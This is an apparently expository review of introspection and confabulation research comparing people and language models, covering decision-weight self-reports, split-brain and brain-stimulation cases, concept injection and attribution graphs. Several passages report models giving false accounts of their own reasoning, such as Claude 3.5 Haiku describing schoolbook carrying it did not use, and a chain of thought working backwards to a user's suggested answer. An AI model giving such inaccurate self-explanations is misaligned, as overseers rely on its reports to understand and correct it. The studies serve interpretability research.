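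Earlier research of this kind had assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes. Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts: relying on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that matters, and noting which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, so there are six possible methods, including the full calculation. Only 40 percent of participants used the full calculation.

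| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same as the first row, using only each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Participants who named the best-fitting method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

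About half the participants in the homes studies relied on a single attribute, as did 15 percent in the films study. These participants score 1.0 if they name the right attribute and about −0.13 if they name any other, and most named the right one. Excluding them lowers the mean correlation by only about 0.05, but in a regression that pools everyone's weights, it lowers the standardised coefficient for the first homes study from 0.65 to 0.44.

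People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. They did much better than random guessing, which would have been right a sixth of the time, but between 53 and 65 percent named a method other than the one that best fit their choices. This figure is the closest the studies come to a confabulation rate, though it is probably too high because the fitting procedure also makes mistakes. When Morris and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated choosers, it missed the correct shortcuts in perhaps 10 to 20 percent of cases.

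Most of the errors don't look like near ties, though. On average, the method a participant named was about half as probable as the best-fitting one (46, 45 and 56 percent). Participants who named the best-fitting method count as 100 percent in this average, so the methods the others named must have been only about 14 to 17 percent as probable on average.

Accuracy varied from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits the researchers measured, including people's own ratings of their self-insight, predicted it. Each person's correlation was calculated from only nine pairs of numbers, so some of this variation is noise.

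The fitted weights are estimates based on the assumptions that a person's weights stayed the same for all 100 choices and that the attributes didn't interact. Morris and colleagues argue that any errors add noise and make people look less accurate than they are, so their figures are lower bounds. That is reasonable for random errors, but their exclusions bias the figures upward. They dropped almost a quarter of the 1,500 people they recruited, mostly for signs of inattention or misunderstanding. One filter removed anyone who gave incoherent answers about whether they preferred more or less of an attribute, even though such answers are errors in the self-reports the study was measuring.

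The task also made the possible influences unusually obvious by listing them in a table beside each option. Morris and colleagues accept that people may know less about influences that aren't spelled out. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers failed to notice the effect of position, which no such table would include. The method can show that people know how much size and rent mattered to them, but not whether they would notice an unlisted influence.

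Even so, the correlation surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a mean correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. On average, they predicted that 36 percent of people would name the right method, which was almost exactly correct.

### Whether watching the choices is enough

In the other two studies, 421 observers each watched all 100 choices by one earlier participant and then answered the same questions about that person, with a bonus for accuracy. This comparison is more demanding than the one Nisbett and Bellows used, because their observers had only a general description of the situation.

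The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices. The deciders were also 24 to 35 percent more likely than observers to name the right method. Watching someone's choices therefore reveals a lot about how they chose homes and less about how they chose films, but the deciders knew something more in both cases.

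That extra knowledge may not have come from introspection. A decider could remember earlier house-hunting, or believe "I'm someone who would hate a small home". If so, people with more experience of such choices should have been more accurate, and observers should have made better guesses about deciders of a similar age and background. Morris and colleagues found neither pattern, but they accept that this doesn't rule out the explanation. They suggest testing it by changing how someone chooses in a way the person couldn't predict, then checking whether the person's report changes to match.

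The ground truth is also limited because the researchers calculated the "true" weights from the choices, so an observer who did the same calculation would match them exactly. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes this point about the language-model version of the experiment. The human results show that deciders know their weights better than other people can guess them from watching, but they can't show that deciders know anything the choices don't reveal.

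### Models trained on random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues introduced the test with fictitious characters in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), and Atkinson and colleagues later adopted it. The 2025 study trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat to buy. As in the later study, the weights behind the characters' choices were random and never appeared in the training examples.

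The models' later choices followed the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only the weights. The reports correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights fitted to the choices. When the original models, without this training, answered the same questions, their reports correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the trained models' weights, so common sense can't explain the trained models' accuracy. The trained models also couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because those were in other conversations.

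Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Accuracy also improved for new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

The preferences a model has before any preference training are the closest counterpart to a person's own, but the model may report them accurately just by relying on common sense. Atkinson and colleagues found that, even before such training, most of their models reported the weights behind their choices more accurately than chance. They suspect that the same common sense shaped both the choices and the reports.

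Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All of them learned to make the choices well, but only the largest came to report the random weights accurately. Its faithfulness rose from 0.25 to 0.83, while its choices improved only slightly. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, and the researchers offer only a speculative explanation.

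The 0.83 is a favourable figure because the researchers tried 15 training set-ups and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness. The early score of 0.25 also depends on how they questioned the model, since its reports were comparatively accurate throughout training when they let it reason before answering.

### Whether deciding and reporting share a mechanism

If a model learned Macbeth's weights only from his choices, an accurate report of those weights must come from that training. But the training could have left two separate traces, one that drives the choices and another that produces the description. Singh and colleagues raise this possibility, and Plunkett and colleagues allow for something similar. The report would then be accurate but not grounded, because changing what drives the choices would not change the description.

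Atkinson and colleagues tested for this by measuring how far deciding and reporting depend on the same parts of the network:

1. They took the 32-billion-parameter model at two points in its training, an early one when it reported badly and a later one when it reported well, and froze both versions.
2. To each version they added a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, and trained it on the choices of one new character.
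3. They turned the adapter up gradually from off to on, estimating how much each part of it contributed to the model's decisions. They did the same for its reports.
4. They compared the two sets of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the two sets are unrelated.

Freezing the rest of the model matters because both tasks also need general abilities, such as reading the question. The frozen weights already provide these, so the adapter should contain little besides the new character's preferences.

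Across 32 pairs of adapters, the average overlap was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. Reporting relied most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Deciding also relied most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. The researchers suggest that a model can describe a preference only if training stores it early enough in the network for the layers that produce the description to use it. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported badly did much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

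The contribution scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the models. They switched on only the adapter parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect. This result is closer to what grounding requires because it shows that the same parts influence both the choice and the description.

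The main weakness is that every faithful model used the later version and every unfaithful model used the earlier one, so the overlap might reflect something else that changed during training. A check within the earlier version alone gave much weaker support. Characters with more overlap also had more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.20 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38).

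The researchers also kept only pairs with faithfulness below 0.3 in one model and above 0.9 in the other. The gap was still 0.21 in ten pairs chosen without any filter, so this selection doesn't explain the result. But scores in the two groups overlap, so one model's score isn't enough to determine whether its report is grounded. An accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", or the method might have missed the connection.

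Another way to test for grounding is to change a model's behaviour and see whether its explanations change to match, much as Morris and colleagues proposed for people. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained it to say how removing a cue, such as a hint in an exam question, would change its response. The training answers described the original model and stayed fixed, but the model's behaviour shifted slightly during training, so some of those answers became false.

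When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation favoured the new behaviour 79 percent of the time for exam hints, 82 percent for moral judgements of Reddit posts, and 63 percent for refusals of users' requests. A model that only copied its training would have kept giving the outdated answers.

This happened only when the training also penalised the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. Guo and colleagues think explanations continue to match the model's behaviour as long as the training answers remain mostly true of the model, though one of their tests, which varied the learning rate, gave evidence against this.

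The researchers also copied activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on the model's answer and on its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the model trained without it. The second model's explanations lagged behind its behaviour, so a moderate correlation isn't enough to establish grounding.

### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

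Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced a version of the observer test for models in *Looking Inward* (October 2024). They asked a model questions such as "What would be the second character of your output?" about prompts it had not yet answered. They used the same examples to train one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's.

| Model whose behaviour they tested | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
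|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model did better at predicting itself, so a difference in capability didn't fully explain the advantage. More training data didn't close the gap. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, it predicted its new behaviour with 35.4 percent accuracy, against 21.7 percent for its old behaviour, even though they hadn't trained it to answer questions about the new behaviour.

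Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could do this by working out its response internally and then reading off the second character. That would be private information about what it is going to write, but not about why. The advantage disappeared when they asked whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change Llama's answer, which is closer to asking about a cause. Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 percent.

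Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict a much wider range of influences on their own behaviour. They used an AI agent to find odd behaviour on real users' prompts, then edit the prompts until it found which changes affected that behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Training made the models' predictions more accurate, even on prompts from a source they hadn't trained on. But the models could have improved by learning general patterns in what affects their answers, and Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the improvement came from introspection or privileged access.

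Song and colleagues dispute the advantage that Binder and colleagues found. In Lindsey's summary, they argue that models predict other models better the more alike they are, and that every model is most like itself. Lindsey agrees that the results don't demonstrate awareness of internal processes, but still thinks models have a kind of privileged access to their own learned concepts.

An accurate self-report can also rest entirely on evidence available to others. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly estimated its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. A different model estimated the temperature equally well from the same prompt and sentence.

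Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations had a small advantage over those by other models, and this held even for Gemma 3 models, which don't produce a separate chain of thought they could have consulted. But the other explanations came from different model families, so Song and colleagues' objection about similarity could apply too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed, which is fair for self-knowledge in general. Knowledge of causes matters more for confabulation, however, and Binder and colleagues found no advantage there when they tested models with challenges such as "Are you sure?"

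### What prevents a direct ranking

Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models' correlations of 0.74 and 0.75 with a human figure of about 0.80 from Morris and colleagues, and suggest that the models report their weights about as accurately as people do. The experiments used the same basic measure, but little else was the same:

| | Morris and colleagues | Plunkett and colleagues | Atkinson and colleagues |
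|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 723 people | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-32B |
| Preferences | Their own | Random, from training | Random, from training |
| Attributes | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Choices behind each set of fitted weights | 100 | 50 | 16, using the model's probabilities |
| Could recall the choices when reporting | Yes | No | No |
| How they calculated the correlation | Average over people | All attributes pooled | Average over characters |
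| Correlation | 0.80, 0.86 and 0.57 | 0.54 and 0.50, then 0.74 and 0.75 after training on reports | 0.25 early in training, 0.83 later |

The method of calculation alone could change the ranking. When Morris and colleagues pooled everyone's weights, the standardised coefficients were 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52. These coefficients are more comparable with Plunkett and colleagues' figures than the averages are. By this measure, the trained models do at least as well as the people.

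Several differences favoured the people. They had just made 100 choices and could think back over them, whereas the models had to report in a conversation that contained none of their choices. Common sense can also partly predict people's preferences, but it couldn't predict the models' preference weights, which were random. Other differences favoured the models. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on examples of correct reports, and Atkinson and colleagues chose a training set-up partly because it produced faithful reports. The people received no such training, although the researchers removed inattentive participants.

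People beat their observers by 0.17 and 0.25, while GPT-4o, before any training on reports, beat the untrained model by 0.44. These leads aren't directly comparable, because the human observers had watched all 100 choices and the untrained model had seen none. To make the comparison closer, researchers could teach people a fictitious character's random preferences from examples, as the models learned Macbeth's, and let an outside model read the choices before guessing the weights.

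## Putting a known cause inside a brain or a network

When researchers train a preference into a model, they choose the cause but still have to estimate from the model's choices how well it learned the preference. They can be more certain if they create a cause inside the subject at a known place and time. Surgeons do this when they pass a current through part of a patient's brain, and AI researchers do it when they change a network's activations while it is running. Split-brain experiments come close to this by delivering information to only one half of the patient's brain.

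### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. The left hemisphere usually controls speech. It also controls the right hand and sees what appears to the right of where the patient is looking. The right hemisphere sees what appears on the left and controls the left hand, but usually can't speak.

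*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes the best-known experiment, in which researchers showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to his right hemisphere. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. The experimenter then asked why. The left hemisphere had no information about the snow, so the accurate answer about the shovel would have been "I don't know", but according to *Creative brains*, the patient said that the shovel was for cleaning the chicken coop.

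The experimenter knows what each hemisphere saw but has to infer that the snow scene led to the choice of the shovel. That inference is fairly safe. *Split-Brain*, a review of this research, reports that patients can use the left hand to pick out an object that only the right hemisphere has seen, while appearing unaware that they saw anything.

The patient who chose the shovel could read with his right hemisphere. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that when researchers showed that hemisphere the command "stand up", he stood and explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

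A patient can lack insight into an action without giving a false explanation for it, though. After researchers showed the word "Texas" to his right hemisphere, a patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, and his comments showed no understanding of why he had drawn it. A patient who doesn't know why he made such a drawing and says "I have no idea" hasn't confabulated.

These are examples from individual patients, not counts of true and false explanations across a sample. Surgeons rarely perform the operation, and most of the evidence comes from a few people whom researchers tested repeatedly. It is also unclear how alike these patients are, since brain damage may have changed what the right hemisphere can do in some of them.

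The speaking hemisphere is also in an unusual position, because it didn't choose the shovel. It saw the left hand point and had to explain the choice much as an outside observer would. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of incomplete information. If so, the interpreter probably works in healthy people too, but may receive far more information about what caused an action. The experiments show that people can explain an action without noticing that they lack the relevant information, but they don't show how often people with intact brains do this.

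### Electrical stimulation during surgery

Before removing brain tissue, surgeons may stimulate nearby areas in an awake patient to find out what they do. Fried, Wilson and colleagues (1998), in *Electric current stimulates laughter*, described AK, a 16-year-old girl with epilepsy. The journalist Simon Singh (1999), in *The secrets of mirth control*, writes that the team stimulated 85 sites in her brain. At one small group of sites, a weak current made her smile and a stronger one made her laugh.

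Each time, Fried asked AK what was making her laugh, and she named whatever she was looking at. She told the surgeons, "You guys are just so funny, standing around like that." When she was looking at the wall, she said the wall was hilarious.

These changing explanations are good evidence that the things she named weren't necessary for the laughter, because the current produced it whatever was in front of her. But the current also made her feel amused, so she may have been right that the surgeons seemed funny to her. Her mistake was to treat them as the cause of the feeling.

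*Contralateral smile and laughter, but no mirth, induced by electrical stimulation* (Sperli, Spinelli and colleagues, 2006) describes a patient in whom a current at a different site produced laughter without amusement. Someone in that state would have less reason to find the surgeons funny, so AK's explanations may have depended on amusement as much as on laughter.

Patients also sometimes recognise that an action caused by stimulation isn't their own. According to *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, stimulating the primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles, can produce movements that patients experience as imposed from outside. Stimulating the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, can instead produce an urge to move, or a movement that patients regard as their own.

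One explanation for this difference is that a current that causes only the movement leaves a mismatch between what the patient intended and what happened, while a current that also creates the urge to move does not. In the second case, a patient who says "I moved because I wanted to" may be right about wanting to move but not know where the urge came from.

In other stimulation cases, patients misreported what happened rather than giving a false explanation for it. *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* describes patients who felt a will to move when surgeons stimulated the parietal lobe. When the current was stronger, they claimed to have moved, although they hadn't. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, stimulation interrupted patients' deliberate hand movements. They didn't realise that the hand had stopped when the current was applied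 to the premotor cortex, but they did when it was applied to an area that processes touch.

We can't estimate a rate of confabulation from this evidence. In *Mirth and laughter elicited during brain stimulation*, Vaca, Lüders and colleagues (2011) found few reports of stimulated laughter and added one new patient. Even if AK were a random draw from all such patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share who would explain their laughter as she did would run from 2.5 to 100 percent.

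### Injecting a concept into a language model

Researchers can give a network an internal cause with much more control. Lindsey's method, called concept injection, works as follows:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it answers. Subtract the average activations for other words. The difference, v, is the pattern for "bread".
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and will do so in some trials.
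3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. While the model reads the question and writes its reply, replace the activations h at the chosen layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection.
4. Ask the same question without an injection, to count false alarms.

A trial counts as a success only if the model replies coherently, names the right concept, and claims to detect a thought before mentioning the concept. The order matters because injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to write about bread. A model that noticed this in its own text could infer the injection from the text alone, as any other reader could.

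Lindsey tested this with 50 concepts on several Claude models made by Anthropic, his employer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 percent of trials at the most effective layer and strength. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 percent.

Common failures included denials of any injected thought, sometimes in replies that the thought had apparently influenced. After an injection of "ocean", one reply was, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections made the replies incoherent. Even successful replies often added details that Lindsey couldn't check and the model may have made up, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

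The warning in step 2 also seems to matter. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" replies from 20 to 42 percent. But only two of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

### Making a model accept a word it didn't write

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model for its reasons. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, models usually replied that it was an accident.

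Lindsey then repeated the test while injecting the pattern for "bread" as the model read the original sentence, and Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often. Injecting the pattern for a different word, or injecting "bread" after the answer, didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to judge whether it meant to say something partly by checking its activations from before the answer.

In the choice blindness experiments, a model's main evidence of what it chose was the text of the conversation. Activations from earlier tokens also remain available to later calculations, so a model may have a partial record of what it was about to say.

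When Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own, it also invented a reason why the word had come to mind, which is the nearest counterpart to AK's explanations. Lindsey had created something like an intention to say "bread", so the model's claim that it meant to say the word may have matched its internal state, even though the reason it gave was false. He measured how often models disowned the word, not how often they gave a false reason, so this experiment doesn't provide a rate of confabulation either.

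### Noticing an injection and naming it

Other researchers have since repeated the detection test on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two large models with 821 concepts. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500 concepts and focused on a smaller model.

| Model | Claimed to detect an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms without an injection |
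|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |

The figures for Qwen and Llama exclude incoherent replies and come from the layer that gave the highest rate in each column. That layer differed between the two columns for Qwen but was the same for Llama. In Llama, about six in ten of the replies that claimed to detect an injection named the wrong concept or none.

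Qwen's wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Of 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (75 percent) were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones came 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to reply, claims to detect a thought were about as common as before, but the right concept appeared much less often at most of the later layers.

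They conclude that the models notice something unusual but can't tell what it is, so they guess. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people invent explanations after the fact. Macar and colleagues' work inside the network supports part of this conclusion, because it found that detecting an injection and naming the concept rely on largely separate mechanisms. When a model names the right concept, the injection may have just made that word more likely, so a correct name is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it first appears.

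Low detection rates may also reflect how developers train models to talk about themselves. Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests and used a weaker injection. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and correct naming from 4.6 to 24.1 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Before any training as an assistant, the same network gave false alarms in 42.3 percent of trials, about as often as it reported real injections.

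The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. In Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues' *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama 3.3 70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, though the same approach helped a Qwen model.

### What the models are detecting

Injecting a concept might make a model more likely to say "yes" without giving it any information about its own state. Trials without an injection can't reveal this bias, because it would appear only when a concept is injected. Lindsey therefore injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" replies.

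Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that more closely resembled the original prompt, and the results were less reassuring. At one of the best layers, with a strong injection, Qwen said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At the best layers, the rates for the control questions stayed below the detection rate, so a tendency to agree probably explains only some of the detections there.

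Macar and colleagues offer further evidence that injected patterns do not simply push the model towards "yes". They made patterns from the difference between two easily detected concepts and also tested the reverse of each pattern. For 23.3 percent of the concept pairs, both the pattern and its reverse led the model to report an injection. If a pattern simply pushed towards "yes", its reverse should push towards "no".

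Singh and colleagues raise a different objection, that a model may detect something odd without detecting that it is in its activations. To test this, they added an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X" to the prompt and injected nothing into the activations. Two models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often classified this as an injection too.

The models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", so they had no way to report an altered prompt. But they still failed when Singh and colleagues added that option. Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen3-32B tended to say that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models, and they don't claim that models lack introspection. Their results show that success on the original test doesn't prove that a model has it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*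 (August 2026) reports finding no earlier study that combined all the controls these criticisms call for.

A similar objection applies to patients who feel that a movement was imposed on them. They may have noticed only that they didn't intend the movement, and might say the same if a doctor had lifted their arm. Their report would still be correct, but their report wouldn't show that they can detect a current in the brain.

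### What rates these experiments can support

| | Split-brain tests | Brain stimulation | Concept injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the experimenter controls** | What each hemisphere sees | Where the current goes and how strong it is | The pattern, its strength and the layer |
| **What remains uncertain** | Whether the picture caused the choice | Which connected areas the current also activated | What else the pattern means to the model |
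| **Typical question** | Why did you choose that? | What made you laugh? | Do you detect an injected thought? |
| **Subjects** | A small group of patients | Often one patient per report | Several models, with up to tens of thousands of trials each |
| **Rate it can support** | None | None | Detection and naming under particular conditions |

The large number of trials makes the rates for models more precise, but these rates don't measure confabulation. A model that fails to detect a pattern injected into its internal state hasn't explained a choice. When Qwen falsely claims to detect a thought about apples, it isn't explaining why it did something either.

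The human and model experiments can't be compared directly. In a human version of the detection test, researchers would tell patients that the current will be on in half the trials and ask them to say when it is on. *Free will debates* points out that researchers who stimulated the parietal cortex didn't test whether patients could distinguish an intention caused by the current from one of their own.

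To reproduce AK's case in a model, researchers would inject an activation pattern that reliably changes the model's choice, then ask why it made that choice without mentioning injections. Guo and colleagues came close when they copied activations between prompts and found that a model's answers and explanations changed together, but they had trained that model to explain itself.

Even a well-matched experiment might not show how often people or models confabulate in ordinary life. Neither normally encounters a surgeon's current or an injected pattern, and these causes may leave none of the usual traces that a self-explanation could draw on. Explanations would then look worse than they normally are. But an injected concept is unrelated to the surrounding conversation, which could make it easier to notice than an ordinary influence such as a professor's opinion.

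## Tracing a model's computation, and errors in the trace

Researchers know the cause when they inject a concept, but they have to trace a computation nobody designed to find out what produced an ordinary answer. Two companion papers from Anthropic do this with attribution graphs, which map the internal features that contributed to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

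### Building an attribution graph

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to be active in many unrelated contexts. The researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 5. They build and test a graph in five steps:

1. Train a readable substitute for part of the network. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. The substitute learns to reproduce the output of these blocks using features, with a penalty for using many at once. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
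2. Run the model on one prompt and record the active features. Wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's, add the difference as an "error node", so that the two match exactly on that prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Discard the features and connections that have little influence on the answer. Label the rest by reading examples of text that activate them, and group similar ones together.
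5. Suppress or replace a group of features in the original model, and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

In step 3, the contribution of feature s to feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ

where aₛ is how active s is and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t on that prompt. The total input to t is the sum of these contributions. The sum is this simple only because the researchers hold the model's attention fixed. They take for granted which earlier tokens the model draws on and don't try to explain why.

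Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital features both promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

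The swap is good evidence because the original model produced "Sacramento." *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that if a substitute misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

The graph also contains a weaker route from Dallas to Austin that skips the Texas step. If the model's explanation were "I worked out that Dallas is in Texas, then recalled the capital of Texas", it would be incomplete but not false, because it would describe one real route and omit the other.

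### How the model adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses several paths in parallel. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for sums near 92. Another path works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

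Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing features. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path failed but the estimate stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if both numbers had ended in 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, rather than the 92 expected if both numbers had ended in 6. They warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

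Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model to give the sum in one word and briefly explain how it got the answer. The model described the method that schools teach. The researchers also traced how the model computed the sum in this conversation and found the same features as before.

| What the model said it did | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Added 6 and 9 to make 15 | A feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, which promotes answers ending in 5 |
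| Carried the 1 | No corresponding step |
| Added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9 | An estimate of the whole sum, near 92 |

The explanation is partly right, since the model did handle the last digits separately, but the graph shows no evidence of the other steps in the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process, so the explanation need not match the calculation.

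If the trace is right, the model's explanation is a confabulation. It is a false account of what the model did, with no sign of an intent to deceive, and an outside observer who knew how schools teach addition would have given the same one. However, the graph is for the answer, 95, and not for the words of the explanation, so it shows that the explanation doesn't match the computation but not how the explanation arose.

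### Whether the model was describing a method

The model's explanation is wrong even if "How did you get that?" is a question about method, not mechanism. That reading would excuse the model for not mentioning its features, but carrying a 1 is itself a claim about method. Estimating the total and then fixing the last digit is a different method, which a person could use and describe in a sentence. The model also couldn't have followed the schoolbook method in writing, because the researchers had asked for a one-word answer.

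In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on whether the last digits produce a carry, so disrupting the last digits should also disrupt the tens. In the suppression experiments, however, the model's estimate of about 92 mostly survived. The answers 98 and 91 are less informative, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also produce a carry, so the schoolbook method would have kept the 9 in the tens place as well.

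A better experiment would make the last-digit features represent 1 and 2, which produce no carry. The schoolbook method would then give 83, because the tens digits 3 and 5 add up to 8, while an unchanged estimate of 92 combined with a last digit of 3 would give 93.

A stronger version of the objection is that the model may have taken the question as a request to show that 95 is correct, as a teacher would. Its answer would then be a justification worded as a personal account. An investigator could test this by asking the model to describe only what it did, and to say so if it doesn't know. If it still claimed to have carried a 1, a misunderstanding would be a much less likely explanation.

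Either way, this is one explanation of one sum, so it can't provide a rate of confabulation.

### Explanations that the trace supports or leaves unresolved

A trace can also support a model's explanation. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model notes on a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

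Features for preeclampsia were active before the model answered, although the notes never named the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented. The researchers present this as an example of internal diagnosis, not as a test of self-explanation, but it is good evidence that the model's stated reason was a cause of its answer. The experiment doesn't show that the explanation was grounded, since a doctor reading the same notes might well have given the same reason.

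In another case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model chose to ask about chest pain, and its explanation was partly that chest pain could indicate a life-threatening heart condition. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether this consideration had influenced the choice.

They also traced a chain of thought in which the model worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested. When they changed the suggestion, the reasoning changed to reach the new answer. On a comparison problem that required the square root of 64, the model correctly worked out 8 whatever the user suggested. This helps show how a hint changes the reasoning, which hint experiments leave open. But the graph doesn't show why the model used the suggestion, because that depends on attention.

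### Where the trace can go wrong

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, which may not work in the same way as the original. The substitute's reconstruction error was 21.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5 percent for a smaller research model. Without error nodes, the smaller model's substitute predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it left out tokens that the original had predicted with high confidence.

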